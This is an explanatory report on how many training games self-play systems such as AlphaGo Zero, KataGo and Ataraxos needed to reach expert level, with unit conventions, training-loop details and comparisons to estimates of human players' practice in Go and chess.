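# How many games a learning system needs to reach expert level: estimates, human comparisons and forecasts

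## What counts as a training game, a sample and expert level

The number of games a learning system plays before it reaches expert strength is a common measure of how efficiently it learns. This number has usually run into the millions for machines and the tens of thousands for human champions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that Lee Sedol, the champion who lost a match to an earlier version of the program in 2016, has probably played about 50,000 games in his life.

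On these figures, the machine played roughly a hundred times as many games. That ratio can change more than a thousandfold depending on what is counted, so the terms need to be defined before any comparison.

### How a program learns a game

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A program, called an agent, observes the state of the game, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds it adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, to collect more reward. In Atari video games the reward is typically the change in the score (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*). In Go the agent receives a reward only at the end of the game, plus one for a win or minus one for a loss.

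In self-play, a program plays against itself. AlphaGo Zero started with a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) whose numbers were set at random, so its first moves were random too. The best version so far played batches of 25,000 games against itself, and the network trained on the recent games. Every so often, a newly trained version played 400 games against the best one and, if it won more than 55% of them, replaced it as the source of training games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a loop in which each small gain in strength raises the quality of the next games, and better games produce a better network.

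AlphaGo Zero also looked ahead before every move, using Monte Carlo tree search. Tree search explores the possible moves from a position, the replies to them, and the replies to those. The Monte Carlo version explores only some of these sequences. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation followed promising moves to a position the search had not yet examined, then used the network's estimate of who was winning there to update the evaluations of the moves that led to it. The search usually selected much better moves than the network did without it, and the network then trained to imitate those moves and to predict the winner of the game.

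### Elo ratings and expert level

Players of chess and Go often express strength as an Elo rating. Only the difference between two ratings carries information. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is approximately

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The formula comes from FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older page of the international chess federation's handbook, which describes it as a close approximation to the official tables. In the tables that FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024, a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76 and a 400-point lead gives 0.92. Real results deviate a little. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* examined 836 chess games with a gap of exactly 400 points, and the favourites scored 88.2%.

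A rating also depends on the pool of players used to calculate it. Silver and colleagues warn that AlphaGo's ratings are unrealistically high if calculated only from games between versions of the program, so they included the results of its matches against human professionals to calibrate the scale.

Expert level means a named human standard, and the name matters. Beating a top Go professional is a far higher bar than matching the reference player in an Atari game, who, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), sat the test after about two hours of getting used to the game. Researchers report Atari results as a human-normalised score,

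(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

which puts random play at 0% and the human reference player at 100%. Over a set of games even this leaves room for argument. In a results table covering 26 games, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists one agent with a mean of 105% and a median of 29%. A few very high scores lift the mean above the human mark while the agent remains well below it on most of the games.

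A system's playing level also depends on how long it can think. After a longer training run, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Its network alone, playing whichever move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055. That is slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using search. Both AlphaGo Zero ratings followed the same training games, so the number of games it needed to reach a given standard depends on the thinking time allowed.

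### Sample complexity

A sample is one unit of experience taken from the real task. It can be a game, a move or a frame of video, and a count means little until the unit stands next to it. The sample complexity of a learner is the smallest number of samples after which it performs at level L or better with probability at least 1 − δ:

N(L, δ) = min { n : P(V_n ≥ L) ≥ 1 − δ }.

V_n is the learner's performance after n samples, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. The number of samples needed depends on what counts as a sample, what counts as expert level and how much risk is accepted.

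The choice of unit, games or moves, is the least troublesome of these, provided that both sides of a comparison use the same one. The original AlphaGo first trained on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between human experts, about 178 positions per game. At that length, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contain about 870 million moves and Lee's 50,000 contain about 9 million. The ratio is about a hundred to one in either unit. The comparison goes wrong when a writer compares a machine's moves with a person's games.

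The number of games needed also depends on which level counts as expert. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of its 72-hour run. If it produced games at a steady rate, it had played about half of its 4.9 million games by then. The 4.9 million figure covers the whole run, so the smallest number of games needed to beat a champion is probably a good deal lower.

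The number of games needed also depends on how reliably the system must reach expert level. Suppose ten training runs of the same system reach master strength after one million games, two million, and so on up to ten million. Five million games then give an even chance of success, and nine million give a 90% chance. The 4.9 million figure comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how much the number varies between runs.

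In *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, Ufrecht and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate sample complexity from training runs. They wanted to know whether networks containing a simulated quantum circuit learn from fewer samples than ordinary ones, but the method works for any learner. They train each system 100 times from different random starts, calculate the fraction of runs that meet the performance threshold at each step, and count the steps at which that fraction is too small. Using only a few runs can be very misleading. In their illustration, the averages of five runs favour one learner, while the spread over 100 runs favours the other.

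Every claim has to state a threshold because learning curves, which plot performance against experience, can cross. A learner that reaches a modest standard quickly may never reach a high one. In Go, for example, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, on records of human games. It played better at the start, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

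Performance can also fall during training. Machado and colleagues describe an agent that reached a high score early in training on the Atari game Centipede and then lost the skill. By the formula above, a learner that reliably does this has a low sample complexity because it reached the level early. The estimator of Meyer and colleagues is stricter, because every later step at which too few runs meet the threshold adds to the total.

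Learning theorists use the same term for a related count. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives Kakade's 2003 definition, a bound on the number of time steps at which the learner's policy is worse than the best possible policy by more than ε. The bound must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (2013) requires it to hold across a whole class of environments. This definition counts mistakes whenever they happen and measures them against perfect play. Nobody knows what perfect play in Go looks like, so games of that size need a human standard instead.

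### Sample efficiency, computing, time and strength

Sample efficiency is how few samples a learner needs to reach a fixed level. It is separate from the learner's compute use, wall-clock training time and final strength.

The 2025 Atari results show that an agent can learn from very little play and still take many hours to train. The agents EMERALD, Δ-IRIS and DIAMOND each learn a game from less than two hours of play. On Breakout, with one graphics processor of the same type, EMERALD took 17 hours to train, Δ-IRIS 27 and DIAMOND 75.

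AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, trained quickly and became extremely strong, but it used an enormous number of games by human standards. It played 4.9 million games in 72 hours, or about 19 per second, so it played the equivalent of Lee Sedol's lifetime total in about 44 minutes.

Many papers compare scores after a fixed number of samples instead of counting the samples needed to reach a given score. This is convenient and usually harmless, but it does not show how many more samples a weaker agent would need. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) proposes a riskier shortcut, dividing the score by the number of frames. An agent that reaches 10% of the human score after 100,000 frames gets ten times the ratio of one that reaches 100% after 10 million, even if it never improves again.

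### Frames, decisions and hours of play

Atari results use several units, and writers sometimes confuse them. One frame lasts a sixtieth of a second. Agents usually choose an action once every four frames, and the emulator (the software that imitates the old console) repeats it until the next choice. Atari 100k, the standard test of sample efficiency, allows 100,000 decisions per game, which equals 400,000 frames or about 1.85 hours of play. The older customary limit of 200 million frames equals 50 million decisions, or about 926 hours (38.6 days) of continuous play.

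*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) compares 100,000 decisions with 50 million and correctly gets a factor of 500. Using 200 million frames in place of the equivalent 50 million decisions would mix units and give a factor of 2,000. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) describes the Atari 100k limit as 400,000 actions, but the benchmark allows 400,000 frames. If taken literally, the paper's figure would be four times the experience allowed.

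Machado and colleagues recommend measuring training in frames rather than episodes (single playthroughs of a game). In many Atari games a good player survives longer, so a budget of, say, 1,000 episodes gives more experience to agents that learn quickly and exaggerates their lead. Machado and colleagues also recommend counting skipped frames, because designers choose how often an agent acts. Varying game length is a milder problem in board games. AlphaGo Zero resigned most of its clearly lost games to save computing, so its 4.9 million games include many that stopped early.

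### Searched, replayed and imagined games

The definition of a sample becomes unclear once a program generates or reuses experience on its own. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, for example, has four possible totals. The totals for moves and simulations are estimates that assume 178 moves per game.

| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million |
| Moves in those games | about 870 million |
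| Positions drawn for training, with repeats | about 1.4 billion |
| Search simulations before those moves | about 1.4 trillion |

**Searched positions.** AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves without playing them. The usual convention counts only games played to a result and excludes these searched positions, on the grounds that looking ahead is thinking. A professional also reads out variations at the board, and the 50,000 does not include those.

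This convention is open to question because the program's self-play games were also simulations, run from the rules it was given, and it needed no outside experience of Go. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) similarly disputes the claim that the program learned from nothing, since its designers supplied the rules and the tree search method, neither of which it could have learned. The 2021 review of Atari agents counts more strictly and would include the frames that an agent uses for planning with the real game. That seems right for Atari, because a planner that saves the emulator's state, tries a line of play and then goes back has used real frames from the task. In Go, where the rules are an exact copy of the task, the same principle would multiply the count by about 1,600. If Lee's own reading were still left out, the ratio of the program's games to his would rise from a hundred to one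 to about 160,000 to one. Finished games are the better unit for a comparison with people, mainly because human players also count finished games.

**Replayed games.** The convention is to count a sample once, when the agent collects it, even if the agent trains on it repeatedly. AlphaGo Zero trained in 700,000 rounds, each using 2,048 positions drawn at random from its latest 500,000 games. That comes to about 1.4 billion draws from about 870 million positions. It also used rotated and mirrored copies of the board, since the rules of Go are the same in every orientation. Some Atari agents reuse experience much more heavily. The agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) has a replay ratio of 8, meaning it makes eight learning updates for every decision in the game. Replay takes more computing but no extra samples, so designers rely on it when samples are limited.

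Experience that somebody else collected is harder to count. The original AlphaGo learned from 160,000 expert games of Go, none of which it had played itself. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) limits its agents to 100,000 steps of play but lets them learn from existing recordings first. The 100,000 figure covers only the last stage of learning, so it is fairer to report the amount of recorded experience as well. A count of the games Lee has played has a similar gap, since it leaves out the games he has studied.

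**Imagined games.** A world model is a network that learns from real play to predict what the game will do next. The agent can then practise inside those predictions for as long as its designers can pay for the computing. The Atari 100k convention is to count only decisions made in the real game, which is sound because the model's only information about the game comes from real frames. As the 2021 review argues, those frames belong in the total even when the agent's policy trains entirely on imagined play.

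Combined with the convention for self-play, this has the odd result that a game AlphaGo Zero played against itself counts in full, because the true rules decided who won, while a game inside a learned model doesn't count, because its outcome is only a prediction. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* asks what it would take to build a professional-level Go program that learns from only 50,000 games. A program that watched 50,000 real games, worked out the rules from them and then practised on ten million imagined ones would meet that limit under the Atari convention, but under the self-play convention it would have used twice as many games as AlphaGo Zero.

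Some games appear in none of these totals. AlphaGo Zero's developers saved a new version of the network every 1,000 training rounds and tested each version in 400 games. That adds up to 280,000 test games over the three days, more than five times Lee's lifetime total. They also tuned the search with a network from a preliminary run, and the 4.9 million figure excludes that run's games too.

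## How many games self-taught systems have needed

Published totals for programs that learned a game largely by playing themselves range from about 1.5 million to 5.5 billion games. The table shows how much experience each of the best-known systems used and the level it reached. Figures marked with an asterisk are widely quoted but may be only approximate.

| System | Game | Year | Experience used | Level reached |
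|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program | Checkers | 1959 | 8 to 10 hours of machine play* | Better than its author |
| TD-Gammon | Backgammon | Early 1990s | 1.5 million games* | Close to the best human players |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Go | 2017 | 4.9 million games | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Go | 2017 | 29 million games | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 2018 | 44 million games* | Beat the leading chess program |
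| AlphaZero | Shogi | 2018 | 24 million games* | Beat the leading shogi program |
| AlphaZero | Go | 2018 | 140 million games* | Beat AlphaGo Zero |
| ELF OpenGo | Go | 2019 | 20 million games* | Beat top professionals |
| KataGo, first paper | Go | 2019 | 2.5 million games | Strong professional or better |
| KataGo, final paper | Go | 2020 | 4.2 million games | Stronger than ELF OpenGo |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 2019 | 45,000 years of play* | Beat the world champions |
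| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 2019 | Up to 200 years per agent* | Beat professionals |
| DeepNash | Stratego | 2022 | 5.5 billion games | Below the top human players |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | 2025 | 163 million games | Beat the most decorated player 15–1, with 4 draws |

Silver and colleagues trace temporal-difference learning back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program. In this method, a program adjusts its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of the positions that follow. Gerald Tesauro combined the method with a neural network in TD-Gammon, which played 1.5 million games. Early self-play programs of this kind relied on input features that people had designed for the game, so TD-Gammon also used some human knowledge of backgammon. AlphaStar had more human help, because it first learned to imitate recorded human matches.

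Years of play are hard to compare with numbers of games. If a match of Dota 2, a team battle game, lasts 45 minutes, 45,000 years is roughly half a billion matches. If a match of the strategy game StarCraft II lasts 15 minutes, 200 years is about 7 million matches. The StarCraft figure is for one agent, but DeepMind trained a league of agents against each other.

Nearly every total in the table, including AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, is the number of games a run used rather than the number it needed. DeepMind ended each AlphaZero run after 700,000 network updates, so the number of games depended partly on how fast its computers could play. An earlier version of the AlphaZero paper gives 21 million games for Go instead of 140 million. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used six times as many games as the three-day run, but its network was also twice as deep and it reached a much higher level. It beat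 AlphaGo Master 89–11, and Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

The sample games that Silver and colleagues published show how quickly the three-day run learned. After three hours the program was greedily capturing stones, much like a human beginner. Assuming a steady rate of play, it had completed about 200,000 games by then, four times the estimate for Lee Sedol's lifetime. After 19 hours, or about 1.3 million games, it grasped which groups of stones would survive. It came to understand ladders only much later in training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

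### Where AlphaGo Zero's games and computing went

Each turn of AlphaGo Zero's training loop has four steps, and they draw on games and computing in very different proportions.

**Search.** Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. At every position inside a simulation it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through move a, P(a) is the probability the network gives the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high probability and that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the search increasingly chooses moves with a high average evaluation.

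**Move targets.** After each search, the program converts the visit counts into probabilities, which the network learns to predict. If 800 of the 1,600 simulations went to one move, for example, the target for that move is about 50%. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move has some chance of being tried.

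**Game result.** When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost.

**Network update.** The network produces move probabilities p and a predicted result v for each position. Training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when p matches the search probabilities π. The last is a small penalty on large values of the network's adjustable numbers θ, which discourages the network from memorising individual games.

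The updated network then guides the search in the next games.

A game lasts about 178 moves and supplies one move target per move. Each target takes 1,600 simulations, so a game takes about 285,000. The same game supplies only one result, which all 178 positions share. The system therefore needs games mainly to learn to judge who is winning, because learning to choose moves takes mostly computing.

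Updating the network takes far less computation than search. The three-day run made about a thousand search simulations for every position it sampled for training. Even if training on a position takes several times as much computation as evaluating one, search accounts for more than 99% of the total.

A designer can therefore trade simulations per move against the number of games. Halving the simulations per move allows about twice as many games with the same computing, but the move targets in each game are weaker. The best balance probably depends on the game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that an allocation of computing that suits long Go games may not suit chess.

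### KataGo: fewer games or cheaper games?

KataGo, an open-source Go program, is the best evidence on how many of AlphaGo Zero's training games were avoidable. Like AlphaGo Zero, it starts from random play and uses no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes several changes to the training process, most of them aimed at getting more information out of each game or each unit of computing.

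Playout cap randomisation is the change that most directly affects the trade-off between games and computing (a playout is another name for a simulation). KataGo searches thoroughly on a random quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and it records only the thoroughly searched turns for training. For most of the main run, thorough searches were limited to 1,000 positions in the search tree and quick ones to 200, an average limit of 400 per turn. KataGo could therefore complete about 2.5 times as many games as a program that always searched to 1,000, using the same computing. It got many more game results and lost relatively few good move targets.

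Other techniques make each game more informative. KataGo's network predicts the winner, the final score and which player will own each point of the board. Wu argues persuasively that the extra predictions help the network locate its mistakes. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, and learns only that it lost, it has to work out over many games which part of the board was responsible. Comparing predicted ownership with final ownership shows the error directly in that corner, so the network should need fewer games to correct it. The network also predicts the opponent's next move, which gives it another target to learn from with almost no extra computation.

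To encourage exploration, KataGo gives unusual moves a minimum number of playouts. It then removes the wasted playouts from the training target so that the network doesn't learn to imitate moves that turned out to be bad. The network also contains layers that summarise the whole board, which helps because a fight in one corner can affect another. Wu also supplied some features specific to Go, such as how close a group of stones is to capture, so KataGo has less to learn from its own games than AlphaGo Zero did.

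The first version of Wu's paper, from 2019, compared a training run of about a week with Leela Zero, a public project that reproduced AlphaGo Zero's method on volunteers' computers. Wu measured computing by the number of evaluations by a standard-size network, and also listed the number of games. The savings in this table are calculated from those figures.

| Approximate strength | Leela Zero's games | KataGo's games | Saving in games | Saving in computing |
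|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong club player | 4.0 million | 0.4 million | 10-fold | 82-fold |
| Top amateur | 5.3 million | 1.0 million | 5-fold | 34-fold |
| Strong professional or better | 7.1 million | 2.5 million | 3-fold | 5-fold |

KataGo reduced both the number of games and the computing needed, but it reduced the computing more. At club strength, it used 82 times less computing, because it played a tenth as many games and used about an eighth as much computing on each. It still needed hundreds of thousands of games to play like a good club member. At professional strength, it played just over a third as many games and used just over half as much computing on each.

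The comparisons are approximate. The paired versions differ by up to about 50 Elo points, and Wu had to estimate Leela Zero's computing from its public training data. The labels for human strength are his own estimates and assume good hardware. These errors are unlikely to reverse the clear pattern that KataGo's advantage was largest at amateur strength and much smaller near the top.

The final version of the paper reports a longer run with a larger network. Over 19 days, on fewer than 30 graphics processors, KataGo played 4.2 million games and became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. Wu puts the computing at 1.4 processor-years, against about 74 for ELF OpenGo, a 50-fold reduction. ELF OpenGo is usually said to have played 20 million games, so KataGo needed about a fifth as many, and each game took about a tenth of the computing. Wu also estimates, conservatively,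 that KataGo used computing at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero.

The fivefold saving in the first version and the 50-fold saving in the final one are compatible because they come from different runs and were measured against different opponents. ELF OpenGo's training was resource-intensive, while Leela Zero's at the same stage was fairly efficient.

Wu's figures imply that KataGo's changes improved sample efficiency, measured in games, by less than one order of magnitude over work such as ELF OpenGo, and compute efficiency by a little under two. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) overstates both improvements as "several orders of magnitude".

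KataGo has continued to train, and by 2022 its latest networks had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 processor-days, against 513 for the run in Wu's final paper. The KataGo project's public run, which began in November 2020 from the best network of an earlier run, had produced about 92.8 million training games by April 2026, 22 times the total in Wu's final paper. All of these games went into improving a program that was already superhuman.

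Some recent improvement has needed few new games. In March 2026, the KataGo project released a strong network that an outside contributor had trained mostly on the project's existing public games, using a new method of adjusting the network. An even larger network followed in April, and the project plans to switch its self-play to transformers, the type of network that language models use. Later designs can reuse the existing games, so it is increasingly unclear how many games any one network needed.

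### Stratego and other recent systems

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and has to infer the opponent's pieces from how they move. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind's DeepNash trained on 5.5 billion games but did not reach the level of the top human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which reached that level with 163 million games and cost less than $8,000 to train.

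Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. These conditions made the match a demanding test of expert level, because an ordinary match can miss flaws that a determined opponent would find. Specially trained attackers beat KataGo by exploiting such flaws. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. DeepNash had won 19 of 28 at the 2023 event and lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

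Ataraxos therefore became stronger than DeepNash with about a thirty-fourth of the games. This comparison is by Ataraxos's developers, and the two programs never played each other, because DeepMind told the developers that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Since Ataraxos did better against people, it probably needed less than a thirty-fourth of DeepNash's games to match DeepNash's strength.

Ataraxos trains without search, unlike AlphaGo Zero, and this difference matters when comparing their game counts. It picks each move directly from its network, plays the game out and makes the moves that led to wins more likely. Hidden information can make this kind of learning cycle between strategies, because a bluff works only until the opponent expects it, and then the best reply changes. Sokota and colleagues controlled this by penalising play that became too predictable. They used a strong penalty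 and large updates early in training, then reduced both.

Sokota and colleagues also trained Ataraxos only on the moves that turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. This cut the time for each round of training by a factor of about 2.5. Surprisingly, it also reduced the number of moves Ataraxos needed to reach a given strength. They say the effect needs more investigation.

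The 163 million games contained 208 billion moves, or nearly 1,300 per game. Ataraxos played 33 times as many games as AlphaGo Zero did in its three-day run, and about 240 times as many moves. But AlphaGo Zero's 1.4 trillion simulations required about seven times as many network evaluations as Ataraxos needed to choose its moves. The networks also differ in size and design. Because AlphaGo Zero used search, each of its games took more computation than an Ataraxos game and taught it more.

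Ataraxos does search when it plays people. A second network, trained on games between finished copies of the program, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and Ataraxos then tests moves against those predictions. In the developers' tests, search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. The 163 million games do not include those used to train the second network.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game that also hides information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Like Ataraxos, it learned only from the most informative moves, which halved the computation needed for each round. The number of games it played can't be determined from the training time, but the simulator alone can run more than 40 million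 frames per second on one processor, so a week allows for an enormous number.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a Go program trained with a model-free method, meaning its learning rule does not look ahead with a model of the game. The program learned from stored games as well as new ones. Liu and Wang present this as the first demonstration that model-free learning can master Go efficiently. If other groups confirm the result, AlphaGo Zero's compute-heavy search during training is one option among several, even for Go.

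### Which features of a game raise the count

It would be useful to predict from a game's rules how many games a program will need. Four features of a game could plausibly raise that number, but past results don't fit any of them neatly.

TD-Gammon, which learned a dice game, has the lowest count in the table, even though **chance** should make learning slower. A good move can lose to an unlucky roll, which makes the result a less reliable measure of the quality of play. A common explanation for the low count is that the dice push the program into varied positions, so it explores without any special mechanism.

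Some of the highest counts are for games with **hidden information**. One likely reason is that the value of a position in Stratego, unlike in chess, depends on what the player might have done in other positions, because the opponent's beliefs depend on how the player would have moved other pieces. Another is that strong players have to randomise, so weaker players beat them more often than in chess and each result provides less information. But the Stratego programs also trained without search, which itself raises the number of games needed.

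**Length** increases the number of decisions behind each result. A Stratego game in Ataraxos's training had about seven times as many moves as a typical game of Go, and a Dota 2 match contains thousands of decisions. Length could help explain why systems needed so many games of each, but both games also have hidden information, and the two effects are hard to separate.

**The number of possible actions** does little to explain how many games a system needed to learn a board game. A Go player can choose from up to 361 points, while a chess player typically has a few dozen legal moves. But AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, nine times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run of Go.

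The learners differ too much for the table to isolate any of these effects. In Go alone, totals for superhuman or near-superhuman programs range from 2.5 million to 140 million games, a factor of 56. The two Stratego totals differ by a factor of 34. These programs differ in strength, network, amount of search and built-in knowledge, and most of the totals come from one run each. The table also covers only eight games, and the four features tend to occur together, so almost any rule could be made to fit.

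The compute needed to play each game also affects the count. Sokota and colleagues wrote a simulator designed for roughly 10 million Stratego positions per second, and at that speed there is little reason to limit the number of games. Wu's games took more compute because each move required a search, so he had a strong incentive to learn more from each one. A high total can therefore mean either that a game is hard to learn or that it is fast to simulate.

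A better test would train one learner on many games, several times each, and count how many games it played before reaching the same human standard. Sokota and colleagues did part of this by using the same techniques on Stratego, a shorter version called Barrage, and the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu. That removes much of the variation between learners, but the standards still differ. They tested against human champions in Stratego and Barrage, against other programs in dou dizhu, and by average score in Hanabi, which is a cooperative game.

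## How many games human experts play

The estimate that Lee Sedol had played 50,000 games comes from one sentence in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues released in April 2016, a month after Lee lost to AlphaGo. They wrote that he had "probably" played around that many but gave no source or calculation, although they attributed AlphaGo's game totals to its developers.

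*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, gave respondents the same number as a reference point, again qualified with "probably". It cited Lake's paper, so it repeats the same guess rather than adding a second one.

### Checking the estimate

CGTN's *South Korean Go master Lee Sedol announces retirement after 24 year career* (2019) reports that Lee started playing at six, turned professional in 1995 and retired at 36. He was about 33 when Lake and colleagues made their estimate, so he had been playing for about 27 years. Their figure of 50,000 games works out to about 1,850 a year, or five every day.

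Official games make up very little of this total. According to Asia Business Daily's *[Stones and Stories] Behind the Monumental 1,000 Wins Lies Hundreds of Defeats*, another Korean professional, Won Seongjin, took nearly 25 years to reach 1,000 wins and lost 515 games in that time, which is about 61 games a year. At the same rate, Lee would have played about 1,300 official games between 1995 and 2016, less than 3% of the total. The rest would have to be practice games.

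| Games a day | Days a year | Total over 27 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 8,100 |
| 2 | 300 | 16,200 |
| 3 | 300 | 24,300 |
| 5 | 365 | 49,275 |
| 10 | 300 | 81,000 |

Five games a day is plausible for a child in full-time training but hard to keep up for an adult whose official games last for hours. At an hour each, 50,000 games would take 50,000 hours. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* reports that international-level performers in many fields have often accumulated between 3,000 and 40,000 hours by their peak, including study. Lee could have reached 50,000 games only if many of them were quick. An average of two or three a day seems more likely, which would make the estimate two or three times too high, though probably still within a factor of ten of the true number.

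### The ratios

The next table compares the machine totals from the previous section with 50,000 games and with a lower guess of 20,000.

| Training run | Games | Ratio to 50,000 | Ratio to 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, first paper | 2.5 million | 50 | 125 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 98 | 245 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 580 | 1,450 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Lee | about 100 million | 2,000 | 5,000 |

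The last row is the least certain. Lake and colleagues write that AlphaGo played 30 million games against itself in each round of training, and that DeepMind retrained it several times against stronger versions before the match. They put the total at 100 million games "or more", not counting the human games it started from.

These ratios compare all the games each side had played, which is more than either needed to reach expert level. About halfway through its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten Lee, and counting only the games up to that point lowers the ratio from 98 to about 49. Lee also became an expert long before 2016. He turned professional at about 12, and would have played about 11,000 games by then if he had played at a steady rate since the age of six.

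The gap is much wider at beginner level. Lake and colleagues note that after a few games, a person can beat someone who has only just learned the rules. AlphaGo Zero still played much like a beginner after roughly 200,000 games. If a person needs ten games to reach that level, the ratio is 20,000 to one. From there to champion strength, the program played about 2.25 million more games and Lee about 50,000, a ratio of only 45 to one. The ten-game figure is very rough, but most of the program's relative disadvantage seems to come at the start.

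### Measured practice in chess

Researchers have measured practice more carefully in chess, though mostly in hours. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, surveyed 104 Argentinian players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. For each year of their careers, the players wrote down how many hours a week they had studied alone and how many they had practised with others, including tournament games. Gobet and Campitelli then used old rating lists to find when players had first reached 2,200, the usual mark of a master.

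The 34 players in this calculation had practised for a mean of 11,053 hours by the time they became masters. The fastest needed 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, nearly eight times as many. The mean excludes players who had not become masters, some of whom had practised for more than 25,000 hours. The players were recalling habits from years earlier, so some of the spread must be error, but it seems too wide for bad memory alone to explain.

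Practice predicts strength only loosely. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reports a correlation of 0.42 between hours and rating among 90 of the Buenos Aires players, so hours account for about 18% of the variation in rating. *Answering research questions without calculating the mean* (Campitelli, 2015) describes a reanalysis of the same survey, in which the most common amount of practice was the same for masters and for players one level below them, at 5,000 to 7,500 hours.

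The 34 masters had spent a mean of 6,727 hours practising with others, which is hard to convert into a number of games. If they had spent all of that time playing two-hour games, each would have played about 3,400 on average. With ten-minute games, the average would be about 40,000.

Counts of rated games are more precise but cover only part of a career. According to ChessBase's *Survey*, future grandmasters play a median of 390 FIDE-rated games between joining FIDE's rating list and gaining the title. In a sample of 591 grandmasters with the same median, one in ten needed more than about 740. These figures understate how many games it takes to reach grandmaster strength, because the count starts late. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, says that until 1993 men needed a rating of 2,205 to enter the list. Most of them were already masters before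 FIDE counted their first game.

Howard also finds that the median number of games needed for the grandmaster title has risen steadily, even as the youngest grandmasters have become younger. FIDE gradually lowered the minimum rating for its list to 1,000, which could explain at least part of this rise. Newer players joined the list at a much weaker level, so they had to improve more after FIDE began counting their games.

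The most active player in Howard's data, the Russian grandmaster Igor Naumkin, played 5,316 rated games after July 1985, about a tenth of Lee's supposed total. Players accumulate games much faster online. SmarterChess, in *How Many Hours Of Chess Study Does It Take*, reports that four regular Chess.com users played 2,831, 5,191, 7,243 and 18,106 games on the site before becoming grandmasters. The sample is too small and selective to give an average for grandmasters, and the counts exclude games played elsewhere. But they make a lifetime total in the tens of thousands believable for someone who plays a lot of fast chess.

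### How human improvement slows down

Howard plots the average rating of 223 future grandmasters who joined the list by the age of 12 and went on to play at least 1,200 rated games. Their ratings climb steeply, then more slowly, and eventually level off. Psychologists have traditionally described this pattern with the power law of practice. If R(n) is a player's rating after n games and R_max is the ceiling, the remaining gap is

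R_max − R(n) = a · n^(−b),

where a and b are constants that differ between players. The main alternative is an exponential curve,

R_max − R(n) = a · e^(−kn),

where k sets the speed of learning.

Suppose that between game 100 and game 200, a player halves the gap to their ceiling. Under the power law, the next halving takes 200 games and the one after that takes 400. Under an exponential curve, each halving takes 100 games. An estimate of how many games a player needs to get close to their ceiling therefore depends heavily on which curve is right.

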